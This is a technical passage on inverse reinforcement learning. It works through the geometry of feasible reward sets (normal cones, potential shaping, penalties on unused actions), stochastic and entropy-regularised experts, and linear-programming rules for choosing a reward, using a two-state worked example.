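The normal cone is the feasible reward set. Since r·d is proportional to the return and Φ contains every policy's occupancy measure, r·d ≤ r·d_E holds for every d in Φ exactly when no policy has a higher return than the expert from the given starting distribution. Kim and colleagues use the same identity, but they normalise rewards, so their feasible set is a slice of the cone.

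Any positive multiple of a feasible reward r is also feasible, so behaviour can't determine the reward's scale. The sum of two feasible rewards is feasible too, and so is any weighted average of them. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the feasible costs still form a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous, provided that costs change at a bounded rate from point to point.

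### Shaping plus penalties

The optimality conditions already give an explicit description of the cone. A reward is feasible if and only if r = M^T v − λ, where λ is nonnegative and is zero on every pair the expert uses. Let e(s,a) be the vector with a 1 for the pair (s,a) and zeros elsewhere. Then

N(d_E) = { M^T η : η any vector over states } + { nonnegative combinations of −e(s,a) over pairs with d_E(s,a) = 0 }.

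The plus sign means adding each member of the first set to each member of the second. We write η instead of v because η can be any function of the state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general version, in which the agent's objective may include a regulariser, a curved term that can, for instance, favour random behaviour. Without a regulariser, linear programming duality is enough. One direction takes two lines. For any d in Φ,

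(M^T η)·(d − d_E) = η·(M d − M d_E) = 0,

−e(s,a)·(d − d_E) = −d(s,a) ≤ 0 if d_E(s,a) = 0.

The first line holds because d and d_E satisfy the same flow constraints, and the second because occupancies are nonnegative. Both kinds of vector therefore belong to the normal cone, and so do their sums. The cone contains no other vectors, because every feasible reward r can be decomposed into such a sum. To see this, take a v that satisfies the support form for r and set η = v and λ = M^T v − r.

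### Potential shaping

The vectors M^T η are the potential-shaping rewards, which pay η(s) − γ E[η(s')] for an action in state s. Along any run of the process, their discounted total is

Σ_t γ^t [η(s_t) − γ η(s_{t+1})] = η(s_0),

because what the agent pays for the next state at one step cancels what it collects there at the following step. The agent has no influence over its starting state s_0, so the expected total is the same for every policy. Adding a shaping reward changes when rewards arrive, but it doesn't change which policies are better than others.

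In the two-state example, setting η to 1 in A and 0 in B gives the shaping vector (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2). An agent that starts in A collects a total of 1 if it leaves immediately, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 if it stays forever. An agent that moves from B to A receives −1/2 for the move and then a total of 1 from A, which is discounted to 1/2, so its total is 0. No policy can collect more than 1 starting from A or more than 0 starting from B.

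Potential shaping comes from work on speeding up learning with extra rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this technique to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and that any other added reward may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the MDP. They wanted a change that is safe without special knowledge of the problem. Here we know the MDP and need only keep one particular expert optimal, so the normal cone contains more than shaping.

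Shaping rewards are also the only rewards that make all actions equally good in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for problems with a fixed number of steps that a reward is a shaping reward if and only if every action has advantage zero under every policy. The same holds in the discounted case. If every advantage relative to a policy's value function v is zero, then r(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s')] for every state-action pair, so r = M^T v. Conversely, under the reward M^T η every policy has value function η, so all advantages are zero.

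### Penalties for unused actions

The vectors −e(s,a) lower the reward of actions that the expert never takes. This doesn't change the expert's return and can only reduce the returns of other policies, so an optimal expert stays optimal. The reward of these actions can be lowered by any amount. As Metelli and colleagues put it, seeing an expert take an action shows that it is optimal, but not how much worse the others are.

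Bounding the reward limits the penalties. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) restrict rewards to values between 0 and 1, so neither the shaping function nor any penalty needs to exceed 1/(1−γ) in absolute value. This limit is 2 in the two-state example. It follows from the analyst's assumption about the reward, not from the expert's behavior.

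Metelli and colleagues also note that strictly positive penalties on all unused actions make the expert's policy the only optimal one. This holds for a deterministic expert, but if the expert randomises, the actions it mixes are tied, so a policy that always takes one of them is also optimal.

### Counting dimensions

With |S| states and |A| actions per state, reward space has |S||A| dimensions. Shaping accounts for |S| of them, one for each entry of η, because different choices of η give different shaping vectors. This holds if M^T η = 0 only when η = 0. If M^T η = 0, then η(s) = γ E[η(s')] for every state and action, so the largest absolute entry of η is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, η must be zero.

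A deterministic expert who visits every state uses one action in each, which leaves |S|(|A|−1) unused pairs and therefore as many penalty vectors. These are independent of the shaping vectors. If some M^T η were zero on every pair that the expert uses, the same argument, applied to the expert's actions alone, would again force η = 0. The total is

|S| + |S|(|A|−1) = |S||A|,

so the cone has full dimension.

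For the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions, reward space has 80 dimensions, of which 20 are shaping directions and 60 correspond to penalties. A perfect record of the expert's behaviour gives only 60 inequalities, one for each action in each state that the expert could have taken but did not. These inequalities don't determine any of the 80 rewards or any linear combination of them.

Each feasible reward also has a unique decomposition for such an expert. The vector η must be the expert's value function, and each penalty is the negative of the corresponding advantage. If the expert never visits some states, every action in those states has zero occupancy and contributes a penalty vector, so there are more vectors than dimensions and one reward can have many decompositions.

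### The cone in the two-state example

In the running example, four vectors generate the cone:

- (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2), the shaping vector for state A, with a coefficient η(A) of either sign
- (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1), the shaping vector for state B, with a coefficient η(B) of either sign
- (−1, 0, 0, 0), the penalty on "A stay", with a coefficient λ1 ≥ 0
- (0, 0, 0, −1), the penalty on "B switch", with a coefficient λ2 ≥ 0

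Each shaping vector gives a return of 1/4 under all four deterministic policies. For the first vector, the products with the four occupancy measures are 1/4 + 0, 1/4 + 0, 3/8 − 1/8 and 1/2 − 1/4.

To decompose a reward, we take η to be the v that the support form's two equations gave earlier, with η(A) = r(A switch) + r(B stay) and η(B) = 2 r(B stay). The other two entries of the reward determine the penalties:

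λ1 = [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2 − r(A stay)

λ2 = 1.5 r(B stay) − 0.5 r(A switch) − r(B switch)

Requiring both to be nonnegative gives exactly the two inequalities that we found by eliminating v.

The reward (0, 4, 1, 0) fails the second inequality. Its coefficients are η(A) = 5, η(B) = 2, λ1 = 5/2 and λ2 = −1/2. The negative λ2 means that an agent in B gains 1/2 by switching once and then following the expert.

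### How the cones fill reward space

Each deterministic policy has its own cone, and together the cones cover reward space, since every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. The cones overlap only on their boundaries, because the vertex is the only optimal occupancy measure for any reward in the interior of its cone. Suppose instead that r were in the interior of the cone at a vertex d_1 and another occupancy measure d_2 were also optimal. Moving r slightly in the direction d_2 − d_1 would keep it inside the cone, but d_2 would then have a strictly higher return than d_1, which is a contradiction.

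Because shaping never matters to the choice of policy, we can remove it and draw what remains. For the two-state example this leaves a plane. Recall that x is the occupancy of "A switch" and y that of "B switch", and that these two numbers determine the other entries of d. Substituting them into r·d gives a constant plus px + qy, where

p = r(A switch) + r(B stay) − 2 r(A stay)

q = r(A stay) + r(B switch) − 2 r(B stay).

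Two rewards with the same p and q differ only by shaping. The cones become four wedges that meet at the origin:

| Policy | Rewards that make it optimal |
|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0 |
| Switch in A, stay in B (the expert) | p ≥ 0 and p + 2q ≤ 0 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | q ≥ 0 and 2p + q ≤ 0 |
| Switch in A, switch in B | p + 2q ≥ 0 and 2p + q ≥ 0 |

The two edges of the expert's wedge in this plane are the penalty on "A stay", which points in the direction (2, −1), and the penalty on "B switch", which points in the direction (0, −1). The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) has p = 1 and q = −2, so it lies inside the wedge.

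The sharpest corner of the kite, where the agent always switches, has the widest wedge, at about 143 degrees. The expert's wedge is about 63 degrees wide. These angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can't be read as probabilities.

On the boundary between two wedges, both neighbouring policies are optimal. The expert's wedge shares the boundary p = 0, q ≤ 0 with that of the policy that always stays, and under any reward on this boundary, staying and switching are equally good in A. The expert's wedge meets that of the policy that takes the opposite action in each state only at the origin, so any reward that makes both optimal makes every policy optimal.

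The same pattern holds in larger problems. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the rule that two vertices of an occupancy polytope are neighbours when they share all but one of the independent constraints that hold with equality at a vertex. The rule is stated for average costs, but it applies here too. If the starting distribution covers every state, the rule implies that neighbouring policies differ in exactly one state. The expert therefore has |S|(|A|−1) neighbours and its cone has as many walls, each with one dimension fewer than the cone. Where walls meet, more policies tie and the dimension drops further, until only the |S| dimensions of shaping remain. A stochastic expert is optimal only for rewards on such walls, so its feasible set has fewer dimensions than a deterministic expert's.

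Geometers call this partition the normal fan. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) uses it to study agents whose losses change between episodes while the transitions stay fixed. A large change in the loss can leave the optimal policy the same if the loss stays inside one cone, while a small change can move the loss across a wall. Hidajat therefore measures a change by the least regret an agent can have using only policies that were optimal before it, and shows that this regret can differ between two changes of the same size by a factor that grows with the length of the episode.

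The distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether they explain the same behaviour. Adding 1,000 times the first shaping vector to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (500, 1000, 1, −500), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But raising the reward for "A stay" from 0 to 0.6 makes it optimal to stay in both states. The expert then falls short of the optimum by 0.05, its occupancy of "A switch" (1/4) times the 0.2 it now loses by switching.

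Restricting the form of the reward confines (p, q) to a slice of the fan. If rewards depend only on the state, then p = R(B) − R(A) and q = −p. This line passes through the wedges of the expert and the opposite policy, but meets the other two only at the origin, where R(A) = R(B). A state reward could therefore explain an agent that always switches, or one that always stays, only if it is constant.

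The cones of policies that differ only in unvisited states merge. If the process always starts in B, the two policies that stay there never visit A, so they have the same occupancy measure. The feasible set for that measure is q ≤ 0 and p + 2q ≤ 0, which is the union of the first two wedges in the table. The boundary between these wedges disappears because it separated rewards only by which action is optimal in A.

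### Zero and constant rewards

The zero reward is the shaping vector with η = 0. A constant reward c is also a shaping vector, with η(s) = c/(1−γ) in every state, because η − γη = c. Shaping vectors belong to every cone, so no amount of optimal behaviour observed in the same MDP, whether from one expert or several, can exclude zero or constant rewards. An agent that plans with the zero reward may follow any policy, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out.

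Kim and colleagues normalise the reward so that its entries sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the uniform reward 1/(|S||A|). They warn that a solver may return the uniform reward, depending on the objective and how the solver breaks ties.

Excluding constant rewards would not be enough, because most uninformative rewards in an MDP with more than one state are not constant. For example, the vector (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2) makes every policy optimal, even though it gives a reward of 1 for leaving A and −1/2 for leaving B. When every state has positive starting probability, the rewards that make every policy optimal are exactly the |S|-dimensional space of shaping vectors. Which non-constant rewards are uninformative depends on the dynamics, because M contains the transition probabilities. To avoid uninformative rewards, the analyst needs a further rule for choosing among feasible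 rewards.

### Limits on occupancy

Some experts work under restrictions, such as a cap on how often they may enter a dangerous area. A constrained MDP adds inequalities Ψ_i·d ≤ b_i to the flow constraints, where Ψ_i gives the cost of each state-action pair and b_i is the limit. The expert then needs to be optimal only among the policies that respect the limits, so more rewards explain its behavior.

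Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the normal cone gains one generator, Ψ_i, for every limit that the expert exactly reaches. The reason is that any permitted d satisfies

Ψ_i·(d − d_E) = Ψ_i·d − b_i ≤ 0.

Adding a positive multiple of Ψ_i to the reward makes the restricted activity more attractive, but the expert already does as much of it as the limit allows. If the expert stays below the limit, the limit adds nothing to the cone.

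Their example has a single state and two actions, a1 and a2, and the agent may take a2 at most 3/4 of the time. The expert reaches this limit, with occupancy measure (1/4, 3/4). The example includes entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomising that shifts the feasible set by a fixed vector. Leaving that bonus out, as they do in an appendix, isolates the effect of the constraint. Without the limit, an expert who uses both actions must value them equally, so only constant rewards fit. With the limit, the cone also includes the vector (0, 1), so every reward with r(a2) ≥ r(a1) fits. An analyst who did not know about the limit would conclude that the expert was indifferent, when it may want to take a2 as often as possible.

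The same thing can happen in the two-state MDP. Suppose a rule caps the occupancy of "A switch" at 1/4, the expert's level. The vector (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes a generator, and the expert's wedge widens from p ≥ 0, p + 2q ≤ 0 to p ≥ 0, q ≤ 0. The reward (0, 4, 1, 0), with p = 5 and q = −2, is now feasible. Without the cap, repeatedly returning to A beats the expert under this reward, but with the cap, the expert's 1.75 is the best possible.

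Subtracting 1 from the reward for "A switch" has a similar effect to the cap. Under the resulting reward, (0, 3, 1, 0), the expert is optimal even without the cap, although always switching is also optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such an adjustment always exists when the objective has no regulariser, but that policies that violate the constraint may then tie with the expert. They also caution against ignoring the constraint and recovering only an adjusted reward, because the expert's own reward may not fit the unconstrained problem. In this example, an analyst unaware of the cap would reject (0, 4, 1, 0) even if the expert was maximising it.

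## Stochastic experts and forced indifference

In most of the examples so far, the expert takes one action in each state. Recorded behaviour is often less regular. For example, a commuter may take the motorway on some mornings and the back road on others. If we assume that the expert is exactly optimal, each additional action it uses in a state replaces an inequality on the reward with an equality.

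### Ties between the actions an expert uses

The action value of a in s is r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')], the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows. By complementary slackness, any action with positive occupancy has advantage zero, so its action value equals v(s). If the expert uses two actions a and b in the same state, both action values equal v(s), and therefore

r(s,a) + γ E[v(s') | s,a] = r(s,b) + γ E[v(s') | s,b].

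Forced indifference means that if an optimal expert sometimes takes each of two actions in the same state, the two must be equally good. If one were better, the expert would gain by always taking it. The implicit description of the feasible reward set already includes these ties, since it sets the advantage of every used action to zero. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this condition to actions with probability "> 0", whereas *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* prints "≥ 0", a slip that would force a tie among all actions, including unused ones.

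The equality depends only on which actions the expert uses, so a commuter who takes the back road one morning in a hundred gives the same equality as one who alternates.

Suppose that in the two-state MDP the expert stays or switches with probability 1/2 each when in A, and always stays in B. Its total occupancy of A is 1/4 from the start plus a quarter of itself (half the visits continue in A, discounted by half), which makes 1/3. Its occupancy measure is therefore d_E = (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0), and the support form has three equations and one inequality:

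- A stay: (1/2) v(A) = r(A stay)
- A switch: v(A) − (1/2) v(B) = r(A switch)
- B stay: (1/2) v(B) = r(B stay)
- B switch: v(B) − (1/2) v(A) ≥ r(B switch)

Eliminating v gives

r(A stay) = [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2

r(B switch) ≤ 2 r(B stay) − r(A stay)

The first line is the deterministic expert's inequality with an equals sign. The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) no longer fits, because under it the expert loses 1/2 each time it stays in A, which puts it 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 below the optimum. Raising the reward for "A stay" to 1/2 creates the required tie, because staying in A forever and moving to B and remaining there are then both worth 1.

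### The dimension of the feasible set

Let k be the number of state-action pairs the expert uses and m the number of states it visits. The feasible reward set has dimension

|S||A| − (k − m).

The feasible set consists of shaping vectors plus penalties on unused pairs. The penalties contribute |S||A| − k dimensions, one for each unused pair. Only the shaping vectors affect the used pairs, and they do so only through the m entries of η for visited states, because used actions lead only to visited states. Those m entries are independent, by the same argument as for a deterministic expert. The feasible set therefore has dimension |S||A| − k + m, where k − m is the number of used actions beyond the first in each visited state, summed over those states.

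The number k − m is also the dimension of the smallest face of the occupancy polytope that contains d_E. A face of a polytope is a vertex, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that the smallest face containing an occupancy measure consists of the occupancy measures that lie below some multiple of it. (The theorem concerns processes that eventually stop, which covers discounting if we read 1−γ as the chance of stopping.) With finitely many pairs, these are the occupancy measures that are zero wherever d_E is zero, so they belong to policies that use only the expert's actions. A direction x within this face must satisfy M x = 0 and be zero on unused pairs. That leaves k unknowns and m independent equations, so the face has dimension k − m. The dimensions of the face and the feasible set therefore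 add up to |S||A|.

Müller and Montúfar (2021) prove in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that when every policy visits every state, the faces of Φ correspond one to one with the faces of the set of policies, and neighbouring faces correspond to neighbouring faces. This gives a simple way to list the faces of Φ. In the two-state MDP, the policies form a square, with the probability of switching in A on one axis and in B on the other, and the kite is a distorted copy of that square.

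The expert that mixes in A has k = 3 and m = 2. It lies on the bottom side of the kite, which has dimension 1, and its feasible set has dimension 3. Although the expert switches half the time, it is two-thirds of the way along that side. A formula of Müller and Montúfar gives this fraction as the switching probability times the ratio of the expert's occupancy of A to that of an agent that always leaves, which here is 1/2 × (1/3)/(1/4) = 2/3. Where the expert lies between the two ends doesn't affect which rewards fit, because any reward maximized at an inner point of a side is constant along that side. The feasible set is therefore the intersection of the cones at the two ends, which is the boundary p = 0, q ≤ 0 in the plane of the previous section.

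### An expert who uses every action

If the expert takes every action in every state with positive probability, then k = |S||A| and m = |S|, and the feasible set has dimension |S|. There are no unused state-action pairs and so no penalties, which means the feasible set is the space of shaping vectors M^T η. These are the shaped versions of the zero reward, and every policy is optimal under them.

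In the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions, if the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state, the deterministic expert's 60 inequalities become equalities and only the 20 shaping dimensions remain. Under strict optimality, such an expert's behaviour reveals no preference among the actions, even if the expert takes one of them 999 times in 1,000.

Few people would draw that conclusion about a real expert, and the geometry gives a reason to doubt that the expert is exactly optimal. Müller and Montúfar show that in a fully observed MDP, only deterministic policies can be optimal unless the reward lies in an exceptional set of measure zero. An expert that randomises and is exactly optimal therefore needs a reward from that set. Such rewards arise naturally in some MDPs, for instance when two checkout queues are identical, but an analyst who sees the expert vary its actions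 in every state should suspect that it is maximising something other than r·d.

### Entropy-regularised experts

The most common alternative is to assume that the expert also values randomness. It maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + β H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice in state s, and β > 0 is the weight on entropy. Let v be the optimal value function of this new objective and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')] the action values. In each state the expert chooses probabilities that maximise Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s)]. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the bracket must be the same for every action. Its common value is v(s). Hence

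r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

The advantage of an action is now β log π(a|s), whereas strict optimality would make it zero. If the expert takes one action three times as often as another in the same state, the more frequent action's value is higher by β log 3.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy with positive probabilities and any function v, exactly one reward satisfies this formula and makes the policy optimal with value function v. The feasible set is therefore β log π plus the shaping vectors. They also note that the reward has |S||A| unknowns, while the policy supplies only |S|(|A|−1) independent numbers because its probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so |S| unknowns remain free. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for problems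 with a fixed number of steps, where π, r and v may all change over time.

With an entropy bonus, the ambiguity is the same |S|-dimensional space that strict optimality leaves for an expert who uses every action, but the set of compatible rewards no longer passes through the origin. Take an expert that switches in A with probability 3/4 and stays in B with probability 3/4. Under strict optimality, p = q = 0. With an entropy weight of 1, the offset log π is about (−1.39, −0.29, −0.29, −1.39), which gives p = 2 log 3 ≈ 2.2 and q ≈ −2.2. This point lies inside the wedge for the deterministic policy that switches in A and stays in B, so the expert's more frequent actions would also be optimal without the entropy bonus.

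β sets the scale of the recovered reward, and Cao and colleagues assume the analyst knows it. Doubling β doubles p and q. If β is unknown, the analyst learns only the direction of (p, q). If β shrinks to zero while the policy stays fixed, the offset also goes to zero and the answer becomes the same as the linear program's.

Choosing v = 0 gives the reward β log π. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic, because an agent with it has an optimal value of zero in every state and so has no reason to look ahead. It restates the policy, as does the reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others.

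Without regularisation, assigning arbitrary positive rewards to the expert's actions and 0 to all others doesn't always make the expert optimal, although Cao and colleagues suggest in a remark that it does. For example, the reward (0, 4, 1, 0) has this form for the expert that switches in A and stays in B, but always switching does better. Their theorem doesn't depend on the remark.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a similar, earlier result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked on dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person always takes the best available action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees and the analyst doesn't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as those of an entropy-regularised agent. The formula can therefore be right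 even if the person doesn't value randomness for its own sake.

### The extension to continuous spaces

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the entropy result to continuous states and actions, for a fixed number of steps. Two bounded rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping reward everywhere except on a null set, which is a set of state-action pairs that the agent meets with probability zero. This exception is unavoidable because a continuous distribution gives any single point probability zero, so the reward there can be anything. The null sets are the same for every reward because an entropy-regularised agent gives every action positive probability density.

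Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Changing the weights leaves behaviour the same exactly when the optimal value has no curvature in the direction of the change, and the directions without curvature are the same for all weights. This helps to explain the contrast with the linear program, whose optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward. Inside a deterministic policy's cone, that value has no curvature in any direction, so a small change in the reward does not affect behaviour. With entropy regularisation, every change in the reward alters the action probabilities, except for shaping and changes on null sets.

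### Regularisers that permit unused actions

Entropy is one of many possible regularisers. Suppose the expert maximises r·d − f(d) over Φ for some smooth convex function f. At the optimum, no move within Φ can improve the objective to first order, so

(r − ∇f(d_E))·(d − d_E) ≤ 0 for every d in Φ.

The adjusted reward r − ∇f(d_E) must therefore lie in the normal cone, and the feasible set is ∇f(d_E) plus that cone. For entropy regularisation with more than one state, ∇f(d_E) is β log π.

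The cone contains only shaping if the expert leaves no action unused, which is always the case with entropy. The slope of −x log x is infinite at x = 0, so moving a small enough probability onto an unused action raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected reward, however large the finite reward difference. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call regularisers with this property steep. The squared norm and the sparse Tsallis entropy, (1/2)(1 − Σ_a π(a|s)²), are not steep. Under either one, the expert may give an action probability zero, and the cone then includes the penalty directions −e(s,a) again.

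Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this in their 2023 paper with one state, two actions and the reward (0, 2). With entropy regularization of weight 1, the expert chooses the actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. The logarithm of their ratio is 2, so the behaviour identifies the reward difference exactly. With the penalty f(d) = ‖d‖²/2 instead, the expert always takes the second action, because moving a little probability to the first would lose reward at a rate of 2 and reduce the penalty at a rate of only 1. The gradient of f at (0, 1) is (0, 1), so the feasible set contains every reward with r(a2) − r(a1) ≥ 1, with no upper bound on the difference.

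If the true difference were 1/2, the same squared-norm expert would choose probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the analyst could recover the difference exactly. With this kind of regulariser, the analyst can identify weak preferences but can only bound strong ones from below.

### What the randomness might mean

The same action frequencies can support very different conclusions about the reward. Suppose there is one state, and the expert chooses a2 in three-quarters of the observations and a1 in the other quarter.

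| Explanation of the randomness | Implication for r(a2) − r(a1) |
|---|---|
| The expert is indifferent | Exactly 0 |
| The expert values entropy, with weight 1 | log 3 ≈ 1.1 |
| The expert minimises ‖d‖²/2 alongside its reward | Exactly 1/2 |
| A rule limits a2 to three-quarters of the time | At least 0 |
| The expert intends a2 and sometimes slips | At least 0 |
| Three-quarters of the experts always choose a2, the rest a1 | At least 0 for the first group, at most 0 for the second |

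An occupancy measure can't determine which row is right, so the analyst has to know something about the expert or look at the data in another form. If the extra actions are slips, for example, treating them as choices creates ties that don't exist under the expert's reward.

Drawing one policy at the start, as in the coin toss between two policies, can give the same occupancy measure as randomising at every step, so mixtures of experts are easy to overlook. In the two-state MDP, (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0) could come from one agent that tosses a coin in A, or from a population in which one-third always stay and two-thirds switch in A and stay in B. The one-third who always stay account for half the occupancy of A because they make more visits to it.

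If everyone in this population has the same reward, that reward must make both policies optimal, and forced indifference holds as before. If the groups have different rewards, the two policies need not be tied, and each group has its own full-dimensional cone of rewards. Whole trajectories can be used to distinguish the coin-tosser from the population, because the coin-tosser sometimes stays in A for a few steps and then leaves, which nobody in the population does. Averaging trajectories into an occupancy measure discards this evidence.

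When the expert randomises in both states, the occupancy measure does not even determine the make-up of the population. The measure (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8), which came from that coin toss, also results from a population in which three-quarters always stay and one-quarter always switch.

An expert may also randomise because it cannot tell states apart. Müller and Montúfar study memoryless agents with partial observations, for which a random policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one. Suppose the two-state process always starts in A, the reward is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the agent cannot distinguish A from B. If it always stays, it never reaches B, and if it always switches, it never stays in B, so both policies earn nothing. Its best policy is to switch with probability about 0.37 at every step, for a normalised return of about 0.13. Because this agent uses all four state-action pairs,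 an analyst who believed it could see the state would infer p = q = 0 and conclude that it had no preferences, although its reward has p = 1 and q = −2.

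## Rules for choosing one reward

Even if an analyst knows exactly how the expert behaves, the inverse linear program gives a set of rewards rather than a single one. The solver's objective or tie-breaking rule determines which reward it returns. Without an objective, it may return the zero reward, which belongs to every cone of feasible rewards. An analyst who has a prior reward can choose the feasible reward closest to it, but an analyst who has no prior reward needs another rule.

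Shaping never changes the ranking of policies in the same MDP, so the only important difference between the rules is how they set the penalties on unused actions. The running example has two penalties, λ1 for "A stay" and λ2 for "B switch".

### Fixing the scale

The simplest way to exclude the zero reward is to fix the reward's size. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani, 2025) requires the vector to have norm 1. Vectors of norm 1 form a sphere, which is not a convex set, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Kim and colleagues instead require nonnegative entries that sum to 1, which keeps the problem linear.

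Neither condition excludes constant rewards or other shaping vectors. Shaping also affects the scale that normalisation sets. Take (0, 0, 1, 0), whose entries sum to 1, and add 1,000 times the shaping vector for A. To meet Kim and colleagues' condition, we must add 500 to every entry and divide by 3,001, which gives (1000, 1500, 501, 0)/3001. The ranking of policies doesn't change, but the expert's lead over the policy that always stays shrinks from 1/4 to less than 0.0001. Gaps between policies are therefore comparable across normalised rewards only if something else has fixed the shaping.

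### Ng and Russell's linear program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives, and calls this a heuristic. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the program in full. The reward R depends only on the state, and v = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R is the expert's value function. The program is

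maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a) v](s) − κ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to (P_π − P_a) v ≥ 0 for every a, and −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max for every s,

where the minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take in s. (Zhu and colleagues write λ for κ, which would clash with the penalties.) The first term compares the expected value of the next state under the expert's action with its value under the best alternative, and adds up these gaps over all states. Neither the minimum nor the absolute value is linear, but both become linear if we add a variable for each state that the gaps bound from above and another that bounds |R(s)|.

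The bounds are necessary because doubling R doubles every gap, so without them the objective could grow indefinitely. The L1 penalty favours rewards with many zeros. It also excludes nonzero constant rewards, which incur the penalty but produce no gap. The zero reward has an objective value of zero, so it is optimal whenever no feasible reward has a total gap larger than its penalty.

In the running example both gaps equal R(B) − R(A), and the objective is

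2R(B) − 2R(A) − κ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

With R_max = 1, the rule chooses R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1 for any κ below 2, and R = 0 in both for any κ above 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. If each state has only one alternative action, their formula for the threshold is the largest absolute coefficient of R in the total gap, which is 2 here. They recommend searching for a κ just below the threshold to get the simplest useful reward.

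The proof doesn't use the optimality constraints, so the chosen reward can become zero at a smaller κ than the formula gives. Suppose an agent always switches between A and B, and its other action in B leads to A only half the time. Only constant rewards fit this agent, so any positive κ gives zero, although the formula puts the threshold at 1/3.

The penalty has more influence when rewards can also depend on the action. The gaps between action values are then λ1 and λ2, and their sum is 2r(B stay) − r(A stay) − r(B switch). The reward for "A switch" cancels because raising it makes leaving A more attractive and going back to A more attractive by the same amount. With all rewards between −1 and 1, the program gives:

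| Penalty weight κ | Reward returned |
|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, anything, 1, −1) |
| Between 0 and 1 | (−1, 0, 1, −1) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Above 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The expert's behaviour is the same in every row. In the first row, the objective doesn't determine the reward for "A switch", so the value depends on how the solver breaks ties.

Zhu and colleagues say that users can set R_max to any positive number, since it changes the size of the entries but not which are nonzero. This is right for a range that is symmetric around zero. They also mention restricting rewards to be nonnegative, which can change more than the size of the entries. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small κ, the program returns (0, 0, 1, 0). With rewards between −1 and 0, it returns (−1, 0, 0, −1). Under the first reward, always staying beats always switching, and under the second the two policies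 tie. Shifting the permitted range by a constant can change the ranking of policies, even though adding a constant to a reward never does, because the L1 penalty measures distance from zero.

Because the objective adds up the gaps, the chosen reward can leave a tie in one state if that allows a larger gap in another. Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16-by-16 grid, and the optimal actions under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so the mismatches must come from ties or numerical error.

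Researchers still build on this program. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses cross-validation to choose the discount factor along with the reward, and finds that a discount factor below the true one often works better when demonstrations are scarce.

### A minimum gap in every state

Komanduru and Honorio replaced the sum of gaps with a minimum that must hold everywhere:

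minimise Σ_s |R(s)| subject to (P_π − P_a) v ≥ 1 for every action a that the expert does not take.

This is a form of support-vector machine, a method that separates groups of points by as wide a margin as possible. The number 1 in the constraints only sets the scale. Zero and constant rewards violate the constraints, so the program never returns them. If ties are unavoidable, as for the agent that always switches, the program has no solution, whereas Ng and Russell's program returns zero or a constant. In the running example, the constraint is R(B) − R(A) ≥ 1. The pairs (0, 1) and (−1, 0) for (R(A), R(B)) are both optimal, as are all pairs on the line segment between them. The choice among them doesn't matter here, since these rewards differ only by a constant.

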